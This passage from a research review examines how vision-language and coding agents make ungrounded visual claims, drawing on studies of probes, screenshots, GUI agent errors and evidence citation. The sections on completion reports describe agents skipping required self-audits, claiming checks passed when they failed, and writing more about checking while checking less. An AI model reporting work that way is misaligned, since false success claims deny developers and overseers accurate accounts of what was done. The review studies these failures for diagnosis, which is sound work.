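Probes detected the black image in Molmo2-4B almost perfectly, yet for 42.8% of the questions the image barely raised the probability of the model saying that it was black. Hong and Quan call this category "perceptual blindness" and attribute it to the part of the model that processes images, but their probes suggest that the information got through that part and had little effect later. In Pixtral-12B, the black image usually did make such statements more likely, but the model answered the questions anyway.

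In 28.1% of cases across all nine models, the image registered and had an effect, but the model still answered. Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% because they counted refusals as invented answers, and Hong and Quan have withdrawn the claim that this behaviour dominates.

The corrected paper also says that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often. The rate did rise from 45.8% to 76.4% between the smaller and larger Llama models, but the table shows that it fell from 45.8% to 40.4% between the small and large Qwen2.5 models. Ahmed and colleagues also found fewer mirages in larger Qwen2.5 models. The much lower rates of the newer Qwen3 models suggest that training matters more than size, although Hong and Quan can't separate training from the other changes between generations.

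An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that noticing is enough. They trained the component that passes image information to the language model so that it better matched questions to the right images, but gave the model no examples of declining. The mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on blank and wrong images rose from 45.0% to 72.6%.

### Guesses from text and invented images

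Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to ask whether a model's internal activity reveals when it is ignoring an image that it does have. Their method compares pairs of similar questions about the same image:

1. GPT-4o-mini paraphrases each question four times.
2. The model under test answers every version with the image and again without it.
3. An answer counts as "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in both conditions and the two responses use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7). It counts as "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model says that it is unsure or needs the image.
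4. If one question has versions of both kinds, the two answers given with the image form a contrastive pair.
5. A probe learns to tell the two kinds apart from the model's internal activity.

The image and the meaning of the question stay the same, so fewer superficial differences could explain the probe's accuracy. As a check, Ben-Levi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses. The table gives accuracy for two open models on three benchmarks, where chance is about 50%. VQA-RAD contains questions about medical scans, and the other two are the expert-level benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues used.

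| Model | Benchmark | Word classifier | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

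The linear probe always beat the word classifier, but sometimes by only one to three points, and each test set had at most 100 examples. The difference probe, which uses the change in the model's activity between the runs with and without the image, looks far better. But the labels also depend on the response without the image, so this probe may largely be detecting whether that response was an answer or an admission of uncertainty.

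The labels are heuristic. If a model calls a button grey both with and without a screenshot, this method counts the answer as mirage-like, even if the model correctly read the colour from the screenshot when it had one.

The linear probes did best on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest this is because mirages come in two forms. In one, the model works out an answer from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers as though it had seen it. They think VQA-RAD mostly produces the second form, because its questions reveal little about the answer.

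Researchers measured how much a question's text changes the probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average change in log-probability was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the text typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and by about 0.7 on VQA-RAD.

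The evidence for two forms is indirect, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. VQA-RAD has a narrower subject and simpler questions than the other two benchmarks, which could make its examples easier to separate. When they trained probes only on questions from the other two benchmarks that seemed to need an image, the probes' accuracy stayed at about 58%. They suggest that a model may need the image for different questions than a person would. They did not test whether altering the signals their probes found would change the model's answers.

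The reason a model describes an interface it hasn't seen would affect which fixes might work. If it calls a button grey because disabled buttons usually are, removing hints from the question might help. If it has formed something like a false picture of the checkout page, those hints may matter less, and developers might have to change how the model represents images.

### Models that were never trained on images

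Language priors, presuppositions and scoring can all affect a text-only model. Kalai and colleagues' argument does not depend on images. GPT-3.5, which made many unsupported claims in the Figma study, was text-only.

Asadi and colleagues describe mirages as a side effect of training on images and text together. But their text-only X-ray model is evidence that convincing visual descriptions don't require such training. That model had learned from answers to questions about X-rays, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary text-only model would write such descriptions unprompted.

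Other causes apply only to models trained on images. Such a model can learn to neglect pictures because it can infer the answers from the questions alone, or it can fail to act on an internal signal that a picture is blank. It might also form false visual content in representations it learned from images. The model may keep these habits when software sends it only text, as Cursor did with Kimi K3.

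When a model summarizes a session from logs, the causes that don't involve images are probably enough to make it call a button grey without having seen it. Training on images might make such claims more common, because the model learns from examples in which questions about appearance come with something to look at. Researchers could test this by giving the same logs to a text-only model and to a vision-language model built from it, then counting each model's visual claims.

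## Does access to a screenshot prevent ungrounded claims?

Access to a screenshot doesn't reliably stop a model from making ungrounded visual claims, even though a screenshot can show details such as whether a Pay button is grey. Coding agents often don't open the images available to them. GUI agents, which operate an interface by clicking and typing, usually receive images but sometimes misread them, and the image may not match the live screen.

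### What browser tools give a coding agent

Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) described coding agents as "programming with a blindfold on". It announced tools that let an agent operate Chrome through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. The agent can load a page, fill in a form, read error messages and network requests, and inspect the page's styles. The 2026 release from Chrome for Developers added automated quality audits and let the agent join the developer's own browser session, so that it can inspect pages behind a login.

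The tools can capture a page as text (a snapshot) or as an image (a screenshot). According to Glama's *take_snapshot*, a copy of the text tool's instructions, a snapshot comes from the accessibility tree, gives each element an identifier, and is preferable to a screenshot. Usage notes in skills.sh's *Chrome DevTools MCP* reserve screenshots for when the user needs to see the visual state, and suggest running a script for details that the tree lacks. Such a script could read the button's computed colour.

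Playwright's tools for agents also favour text. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, every tool that interacts with the page returns a structured list of its elements. For the checkout page, part of the list might be:

```
- textbox "Card number" [ref=e7]
- button "Pay" [disabled] [ref=e8]
```

The agent can use "e8" to click the button without working out its coordinates. Playwright recommends a screenshot instead for checking visual layout, or for charts and other content drawn on a canvas.

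An agent that says it tested a checkout page in the browser may have loaded the page, completed the form and clicked Pay without receiving an image. If it reports that the Pay button is grey, that claim is ungrounded unless it took a screenshot or read the button's styles.

### Do agents open the images?

In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding-agent systems build ten websites and eight Android apps from designs. Each system paired a model with a harness (the software that gives the model tools), such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. For each page, the agents received an image of the design, a file listing its elements and their positions, and a written description.

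Under the instructions for websites, agents had to read all three before writing each page and treat the image as the ground truth for the page's appearance. They also had to audit their own work by reopening the image, going through the list of elements and searching their code for each one. Guo and colleagues examined the run records and found that agents often skipped these steps.

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
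|---|---|
| Never opened the design screenshots | 44.5% |
| Never read the structure files | 20.9% |
| Skipped the per-page self-audit | 73.0% |
| Did not complete verification | 27.2% |
| Claimed success after a failed check | 8.3% |

Codex agents never opened a design screenshot in 71.1% of runs, compared with 21.8% of runs in Claude Code and Cursor. Codex can read images, so Guo and colleagues attribute the omission to behaviour rather than capability. Behaviour doesn't explain every run, because two of the 14 systems used text-only models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Composer 2.5. Composer was one of six models that ran in Claude Code or Cursor. If each of the six had the same number of runs and Composer never opened an image, it would account for about 17 of the 21.8 percentage points.

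Codex agents checked their work immediately after 37.2% of edits, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code and 7.5% for Cursor. An agent can evidently test its code often without looking at the design.

These images showed how the pages were supposed to look. Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents took screenshots of the pages they had built, and the final checklist for websites did not explicitly require them to. Agents could do most of the checks by requesting pages from the command line and searching the code. An agent could therefore open every design image, complete the checklist and still have no basis for saying how its own page looked.

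### Did the screenshots improve the apps?

Guo and colleagues also tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the design screenshots. They scored each control from 0 to 1 for its type and position, and again for whether it worked, then multiplied the two scores. A Pay button in exactly the right place that does nothing when clicked scores 1 × 0 = 0. An app's joint score is the average of these products across its controls.

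Adding screenshots to the written requirements raised the joint score by 0.0071, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.107. Adding the structure files as well lowered it by 0.0228, again with an interval that included zero. With screenshots, the agents made 69.3 tool calls per run, up from 53.5, but the score did not measurably improve.

The interval is wide, though. Both models scored about 0.41 on websites when they had all three inputs, so the data are compatible with a gain of about a quarter or a loss of more than a fifth. The experiment also measured the effect of supplying screenshots, whether or not the agent opened them. If opening them raised the score by 0.04 but agents did so in half of the runs, supplying them would raise the average by 0.02.

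The score also gives little credit for details that only an image shows. The text-only DeepSeek-V4-Flash came sixth of 14 on websites, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The structure files contained the positions, and a control in the right place could earn full marks even if its colour was wrong. Testing whether screenshots prevent false claims about colour would require checking those claims directly.

Many of the faults that Guo and colleagues found would also not have shown up in a screenshot of the finished page. In their audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the websites had at least one control that did not respond, and a Pay button that does not respond can look the same as one that works.

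### When a report says the work is finished

In 8.3% of the runs, the agent claimed that a check had passed when it had failed. One agent building a job board wrote a verification script that would stop at the first error. The script stopped because the download program wget was missing, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison between coding agents' final reports and the records of what had happened. The coding agents' task was to build or improve other AI agents to meet written requirements. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 on agents that the coding agents had tried to optimise, for a total of 9 of 61, or about 15%. All nine of these reports claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure were contradicted.

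In a third type of task, coding agents added features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One documentation-writing agent reported that its run was complete even though four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every test case.

Neither study counts visual claims separately. "The login works" is a claim about behaviour, and many of the tasks that Wang and colleagues set had no interface to look at. Their count also includes only reports that the records contradict. It would omit an ungrounded claim, such as an agent saying that a page looks right without having looked, if nothing in the record contradicted it.

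The studies show that agents sometimes report checks they did not complete, so an agent's statement that it inspected a screen is weak evidence that it did. The record of its tool calls is better evidence. If that record contains no screenshot and no reading of the page's styles, the agent had no evidence from the browser about the button's colour.

Reading the code more carefully may not help much either. Wang and colleagues had a model review the code of every newly created agent. Leaving aside one weak coding agent, Qwen3.6, the reviewer gave nearly the same average score to agents that scored zero when run (44.2) as to agents that worked at least in part (45.8).

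Telling coding agents to test their work might help a little. Wang and colleagues told some agents to write extra test cases and run their work from start to finish. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on a PDF-translation task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on a slide-making task. But each condition had only three runs, and the scores varied so much between runs that the gains could be due to chance.

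### Errors with the screenshot in view

An agent that opens a screenshot can still describe it wrongly. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors in GUI agents into four kinds of perception error and four kinds of reasoning error. The perception errors correspond closely to false visual claims. The checkout examples below are illustrations.

| Perception error | What the agent gets wrong | Checkout example |
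|---|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The state of the screen as a whole | It thinks the payment has gone through, but the form is still open |
| Element existence | Whether an element is there | It reports an error message that isn't on the screen |
| Element attribute | An element's appearance, function or possible uses | It calls a blue button grey |
| Element relation | How elements relate to each other or to the screen | It links an error under the expiry date to the card number |

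The reasoning errors are ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, using faulty logic and inventing facts. For example, an agent may correctly see that the Pay button is disabled and still decide to click it.

Jin and colleagues define an error relative to the information available to the agent, which consists of the current screenshot, the user's instruction and the history of the task. Call this information s. An action a counts as hallucinated if two conditions hold:

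π(a | s) > π(a* | s)

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here π is the probability the agent assigns to an action, Q is the expected result of taking it, and a* is the best action anyone could choose from the same information. The tolerance δ excludes choices that are only slightly worse.

Suppose the screenshot shows an empty card field. Filling it in gives a 0.8 chance of completing the purchase, while clicking Pay immediately gives 0.1. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to clicking Pay and 0.3 to filling in the field. If δ is 0.2, clicking Pay is a hallucination, because the agent prefers it even though its chance of success is 0.7 lower, which exceeds δ.

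Now suppose that the form is complete but a transparent element covers the Pay button, so clicking it will fail. The screenshot looks normal, and clicking is the best choice from the information available, so the definition doesn't count the click as a hallucination. A tool that reads the DOM might have predicted the failure, which can't be detected by reading the screenshot more carefully.

This standard resembles the one for ungrounded claims because both depend on what the model received, but Jin and colleagues judge actions rather than claims. If an agent guesses that a menu contains a certain option and the guess leads to a sensible click, they would probably not count an error, even if the agent stated the guess as fact.

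No one can calculate the best possible action in practice, so Jin and colleagues instead relied on human experts who had the same information. They had the experts label a set of examples, tested vision-language models on it, and used three of those models as judges. The judges named a correct error type for 81.4%, 68.8% and 60.0% of the examples. The judges then did the easier task of deciding only whether an answer contained a hallucination.

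The table shows the share of answers that contain a hallucination for three open agents, before and after extra training. Each agent has about seven billion parameters.

| Agent | Judge: Gemini-3 | Judge: Seed-1.8 | Judge: Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

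All these agents had the screenshot. The rates overstate how often the agents would hallucinate in ordinary use, because Jin and colleagues deliberately chose questions that tend to cause errors. The rates also include reasoning errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common perception errors involved relations between elements. UI-TARS, which specialises in interfaces, made fewer perception errors but more often ignored instructions.

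The training used only about 9,000 examples. Each showed an agent describing what it observes, relating this to the task, deciding what to do, acting, and checking whether the action fits the reasoning. A larger model wrote these descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary training on the selected data lowered the hallucination rate from 57.5% to 39.2%, adding the structured reasoning lowered it to 29.3%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered it to 25.0%. More than half of the improvement came from the ordinary training, before the agent learned to write out its observations.

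The final training stage did not directly reward true descriptions. An answer could earn one point each for having the required sections, putting the reasoning in the right order, choosing the right type of action and, for a click, choosing the right location. An agent could write that a blue Pay button was grey, click it correctly and earn all four points. The training may still make descriptions more accurate, because an agent that reads the screen correctly is more likely to click in the right place. But the reward does not penalize false remarks that don't affect the action.

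### Misread screens in longer tasks

Newer commercial models also misread screens. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, with up to 50 steps per task and a new screenshot at each step. In 73.1% of the tasks, the model misread the visible screen at least once in a way that contributed to failure. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that a dialog is open or that a form has already changed.

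The denominator is all 316 tasks, including the successful ones, which could not receive a failure label, so the share among failed tasks is higher, possibly as high as 88%. A long task counts even if the agent misreads the screen only once. If an agent misread 2.6% of screenshots independently and every task took 50 steps, about 73% of tasks would include a misreading. Errors at individual steps can be much more common, though. On another benchmark, where Choi and colleagues judged each action separately, the model misread the screen in 45.1% of cases.

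A language model assigned these labels, and Choi and colleagues don't report comparing them with human judgements. They told the model to infer a misreading only from direct evidence, not from task failure alone. An example of direct evidence is an agent writing that an image was selected when the screenshot showed a text box selected.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether giving the agent more screenshots, taken from similar past tasks, would help. Success here is the average score. A single task could have several kinds of failure.

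| Images from past tasks | Success | Misread the screen | Missed a hidden operation | Missed the intended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem, the researchers' full method | 27.2% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots reduced misreadings only slightly, and the agent more often missed operations hidden in menus or clicked beside its target. Choi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant parts of the old screens distracted it. Cropping the images to the region each action affected partly reversed the increase in missed operations and misplaced clicks, but barely changed the rate of misreadings.

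Misreadings fell sharply only with AGMem, which combines cropped images, a narrower search for relevant examples, and a language model that checks recent screenshots before each action and blocks the action if the agent seems to have made a mistake. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower search, but they added the checker at the same time, so it may account for much of the drop. Even with AGMem, the agent misread the screen in almost a third of all tasks.

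Stronger models may do better than GPT-5.4-mini, which is small, but misreading is not confined to small models. The latest commercial models still reported missing parts of pictures as present in *MissingBench-Verified*.

### When the screenshot doesn't match the live screen

Sometimes the agent correctly reads input that is wrong. Shao and colleagues collected 335 confirmed failures in which the tools connecting an agent to an interface left it with a false view of the task. In 88 of them (26.3%), the agent or its tools relied on evidence about the screen that was missing, incomplete or not tied to the live interface.

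These figures don't show how often agents fail. Shao and colleagues began with bug reports from 40 open-source applications and confirmed 99 defects. They then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications and counted each one they could reproduce. The result is a catalogue of known weaknesses, and a bug shared by many applications may count many times even if users rarely encounter it.

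The 88 failures fall into three groups, whose approximate sizes follow from the averages in the paper:

- About 35 involved nonexistent targets or successes. AppAgent, which operates phones, tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements. Another agent declared that it had saved a file without writing one.
- About 39 involved matching a target to the wrong place, or rejecting a valid one. LaVague, a web agent, refused to click a partly covered control because its centre was covered, although other parts were free.
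- About 14 involved parts of the live screen that the tools did not reveal, such as a dialog or a column outside the visible area.

Only some of these cases involve a misleading picture. The case of the unsaved file, for instance, is closer to the false completion reports that Wang and colleagues found.

A screenshot can be out of date within a fraction of a second. An agent called cua pressed a key and received a success message before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so its next observation showed the old state. If the same thing happened after a click on Pay, the screenshot would still show the form, and the agent could conclude that nothing had happened and click again. It would have described the screenshot accurately but been wrong about the current screen. Shao and colleagues put such timing problems in a group of about 11 failures, separate from the 88.

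The obvious remedy is to wait for the page to settle and take another screenshot, but some tools never take a second one. Shao and colleagues found code in Skyvern, a web agent, that performed an action and immediately marked it as completed. They wrote a program to search for such missing checks. In 20 other applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects but also raised 64 false alarms.

Taking a screenshot can change the screen. In one case, an agent opened a drop-down menu, but its screenshot tool closed the menu before the agent could choose an option. The agent saw a closed menu, opened it again, and repeated the cycle indefinitely. Each screenshot was accurate, but none showed that the menu had been open a moment earlier.

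A model can still make ungrounded claims when a screenshot shows only part of an interface. A web agent called SeeAct had to find a table column named "topics", which was out of view and could be reached only by scrolling sideways. SeeAct repeatedly concluded that the column did not exist and gave up, although the screenshot showed only that it was not in view.

Playwright can capture a single element or a full page, including the part a user would have to scroll down to see. A full-page image may show an error message far below the Pay button, but it doesn't establish that a shopper saw the message, because the shopper's window may have shown only the top of the page. An image of a single button leaves out whatever the shopper saw beside it.

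Some tools keep reporting the underlying page while a dialog blocks it. An agent may then describe a Pay button as available when the user first has to close the dialog. The browser's own dialogs are especially easy to miss because they are not part of the page, so a screenshot of the page alone can leave them out. Glama's *Chrome DevTools MCP Tool Reference* lists a separate command for handling dialogs.

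Using screenshots changes which failures are common. Agents that relied on screenshots alone failed more often at observing the screen or carrying out an action. Agents that relied on structural text more often misjudged whether they had made progress, because they mistook a new snapshot of the page for evidence that the last action had worked.

For the developer investigating the four clicks on Pay, the time of the screenshot matters most. An agent with browser tools could open the shop, take a screenshot and correctly report that the button is blue. The claim is grounded in the page the agent opened, but it isn't grounded as a claim about the page the shopper saw, which only the recording of the shopper's visit can show.

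## Do rules that require evidence for each claim help?

Requiring evidence for each claim makes ungrounded visual claims easier to catch, but a model can still cite something real that doesn't support what it wrote. These rules work better when a program or a second model checks the citations. No published study seems to have measured their effect on claims about interfaces, so most of the numbers below come from web research, photographs and tests of generated websites.

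### Labelling each claim

A developer can follow this procedure by hand or build it into the software that calls the model:

1. List the inputs that the model received. Take them from the request itself, not from the model's description of it.
2. Split the report into single claims. "The greyed-out Pay button ignored four clicks" contains three: the shopper clicked four times, the button was grey, and the button did not respond.
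3. Label each claim as observed, derived from text, or not determinable. An observed claim restates what an input directly shows. A derived claim needs an inference, which the model should write out.
4. Give every observed or derived claim a locator, which tells the reader exactly where to find the evidence.
5. Open the locator and check that it supports the whole claim.

Four types of locator cover most claims about screens:

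| Locator | Example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Log line | session.log, lines 41–44 | That the recorder captured certain events |
| File and line | checkout.css, line 88 | What the code does under certain conditions |
| DOM selector with computed value | #pay, opacity 0.5, at 14:02:11 | The style that the browser applied at that moment |
| Screenshot region with time | checkout.png, from (600, 540) to (760, 588), at 14:02:11 | How that part of the screen looked at that moment |

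Computed values and screenshots should also identify the session they come from.

Suppose the end of the checkout log looks like this:

```
41  14:02:11  click       button#pay
42  14:02:12  click       button#pay
43  14:02:12  click       button#pay
44  14:02:13  click       button#pay
45  14:02:31  page_leave
```

The model's report has four sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Locator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
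| The shopper clicked Pay four times. | Observed | Lines 41–44 | Keep |
| The shop sent no payment request. | Derived from text | Lines 41–45 | Narrow to what the log records |
| The Pay button was greyed out. | Not determinable | None | Remove |
| An error message was highlighted in red. | Not determinable | None | Remove |

The sentence about the payment request assumes that the recorder captures every request, which the log doesn't establish. The rewritten report would be:

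> The shopper clicked Pay four times (lines 41–44) and left 18 seconds after the last click (line 45). The log records no payment request in that time. It does not show whether the button was greyed out or an error message appeared. The session recording from 14:02:11 to 14:02:31 may show this.

If nobody can determine whether a claim is true, it should have no locator. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) applies this rule to images. Its system decides whether an image supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided, and marks a region of the image only in the first two cases.

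Claims that something is absent are harder to support by pointing to part of a screenshot. The evidence for "No error message was visible" is the whole screenshot. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) tests whether the regions that models mark in aerial and satellite images support their answers. It excludes 5,328 of its 15,027 questions from that test because the correct answer is "no" and the image contains nothing to mark.

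### A real citation that doesn't support the claim

Suppose the developer also gives the model the shop's stylesheet, and line 88 of checkout.css reads:

```css
.btn:disabled { opacity: 0.5 }
```

The model now writes that the Pay button was faded and cites this line. The line exists and the model has quoted it accurately. But the rule takes effect only while a button is disabled, so the claim depends on several other facts:

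- The Pay button has the class "btn".
- The button was disabled when the shopper clicked it.
- No other rule overrode the opacity.
- The stylesheet had loaded.

The stylesheet can't show whether the button was disabled at 14:02:11. The click event in the log is evidence that it wasn't, because browsers block click events on natively disabled buttons. Line 88 supports only the claim that the browser fades disabled buttons of this class unless another rule prevents it. A computed opacity of 0.5 from the shopper's recording would support the claim that the button was faded, but not that it was disabled.

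In the study by Platt and colleagues, GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it cited a search form's code as evidence that a site had no loading indicators. In the study by Li and colleagues, models reading code also approved features that didn't work.

A checker can miss this mistake if its standard is too loose. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a judge accepts a cited snippet as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Line 88 might pass because it concerns faded buttons. It would fail the stricter test in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025), where the checker judges whether the marked region of an image contains all the evidence needed to answer a question about it.

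### Existence, support and reliance

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that software has retrieved. They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the model received.
- The document supports the statement.
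- The document had a causal effect on the statement, meaning that the model relied on it.

The citation of line 88 meets the first condition but fails the second. It may also fail the third, since the model could have guessed that the button was faded, as disabled buttons usually are, and then looked for a line to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

Recent models rarely cite web pages that don't exist, but the pages they cite often don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. A program extracted each claim with its link and opened the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the models, all since superseded.

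| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The support figures may be too low. If a passage has one link at the end, the program applies that link to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Other tests have given different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

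Models' citations supported their claims less often when the models were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. If that is right, a developer who gives a model the shop's entire codebase may get more citations like the one to line 88.

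A model that must cite something may also cite irrelevant material. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), language models audited policy documents using readings of another model's internal activity. The auditing models cited these readings heavily even when researchers had shuffled them so that they no longer matched the text. Larger evidence packages were correlated with more misuse (rank correlation 0.455) but not with more useful reports (−0.029).

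Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations depend on meaning or on matching words:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences and add them to a passage that the model didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation for that sentence has moved to the altered passage.

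The researchers never removed the passage that the model first cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

Khan and Bhuyan found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved its citation for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In a similar earlier test, Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57% for Command R+, a larger model built for this kind of work. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers.

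Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding a model for describing screens correctly might likewise do little to improve the evidence it cites.

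The test doesn't measure reliance directly. The added words repeat part of the claim, so the altered passage offers some support for it. A model could also pass by answering from memory and citing the right passage both times.

Changing the cited evidence is a more direct test. The developer could set the opacity in line 88 to 1 and ask again. If the model still cites that line and reports a faded button, its claim did not depend on the line's contents. For a single report, though, whether the evidence supports the claim matters more than whether the model relied on it. If the evidence fully establishes the claim, the developer can use it even if the model found the citation after making the claim.

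### Tests that ask for visual evidence

Some tests of visual question answering require a model to mark the part of the image that supports its answer. In *VISTAQA*, Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,157 questions about everyday scenes, driving, robots, science and mathematics. The score for each question is roughly:

score = √(answer × region)

An answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The region score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the marked area overlaps the correct one. A correct answer with a region score of 0.36 gets a combined score of 0.6, while a correct answer with the wrong region scores close to 0. For 314 of the questions, the image contains no valid evidence, and a model gets the full region score only if it marks nothing. Nasr Azadani and colleagues report that even the strongest systems did poorly on the combined score.

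*SciEGQA* (2025) checks evidence in scientific documents by cropping the region that a model marks and giving only the crop to a second model, which has to answer the question. Across 14 models, region quality and answer accuracy correlated at 0.98. A strong correlation is unsurprising because the second model sees only the crop.

The same method would suit screenshot locators. A developer could crop the screenshot to the Pay button and ask a second model what colour the button is, without showing it the first model's report. Checking a comparison such as "paler than the other buttons" would need a larger crop that includes those buttons.

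The closest equivalent for interfaces is the accessibility study by Mishra and colleagues. Each of their browser agents checked one rule and recorded evidence for its finding, such as a contrast measurement or the effect of a key press. These agents were no more precise than GPT-5.5 with a screenshot and accessibility tree, but the two setups differed in other ways. Mishra and colleagues scored whether the agents found violations, not whether the evidence supported each finding. They have yet to test whether the evidence helps human auditors.

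### Instructions and enforcement

Simply telling a model to use evidence has mixed results. In the study by Asadi and colleagues, an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised mirage rates. Coding agents skipped a required self-audit in 73% of VISTA runs.

Instructions can still change what agents do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bowerbird*, found that their base model looked at the rendered page after its last edit in only 10.6% of runs. When they tried explicit instructions for two other useful habits, reviewing all the image files together and cropping missing images from the design, the share of runs that included both rose from 4.8% to 63.9%. Neither habit involves checking claims about the finished page.

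A model may also write more about checking while doing less of it. In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent during training on tasks that involved copying a web page. The agent's use of the word "check" rose from 60 to 85 per 10,000 words, excluding common words, between an early period and a later slump in performance, while the share of runs that used the screenshot tool fell from 79.8% to 66.9%. A label of "observed" is therefore worth little unless someone compares it with the record of tool calls.

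Required fields make that comparison easier. If the model has to fill in a claim, a label and a locator, a program can confirm that line 41 exists, that the quoted text matches, and that the cited screenshot was in the request. It can also require every claim about colour to cite an image or a computed style. That rule would reject both visual claims about the checkout log, which contains no images or computed styles. The form must accept "not determinable" with an empty locator, because a mandatory locator will push the model to invent one.

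When the page is available, a script can check the button directly:

```js
const pay = document.querySelector("#pay");
const box = pay.getBoundingClientRect();
const hit = document.elementFromPoint(
  box.left + box.width / 2,
  box.top + box.height / 2
);
const style = getComputedStyle(pay);

console.log({
  disabled: pay.matches(":disabled"),
  background: style.backgroundColor,
  opacity: style.opacity,
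  receivesClick: pay.contains(hit)
});
```

The results can be misleading. If a parent element is half transparent, the button looks faded but its own computed opacity is still 1. The last value repeats the centre test from Cypress' documentation, which checks whether a click would reach the button, not whether a person could see it. The value is therefore true when a visible banner hides the button but lets clicks through. It is false when the button's centre is outside the window, even if nothing covers the button.

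To check a claim about the shopper's screen, the developer would have to use the recording to reconstruct the page as it was at the first click, then run the script on it.

Supporting a claim about what a click did requires comparing the page before and after. The exploration agent in *WebVIA*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), sorts actions into those that fail, those that succeed without revealing new interactive elements, and those that reveal some. These categories are enough to find menus and dialogs, but not to confirm that clicking Pay did nothing, because the click could have produced a red error message, which is not an interactive element.

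### Judges that look at the page or operate it

A second model can check claims that a script can't, such as whether a page looks crowded. It can assess how the page looks at one moment from a screenshot, and if it has a browser, it can also click a button and check the result.

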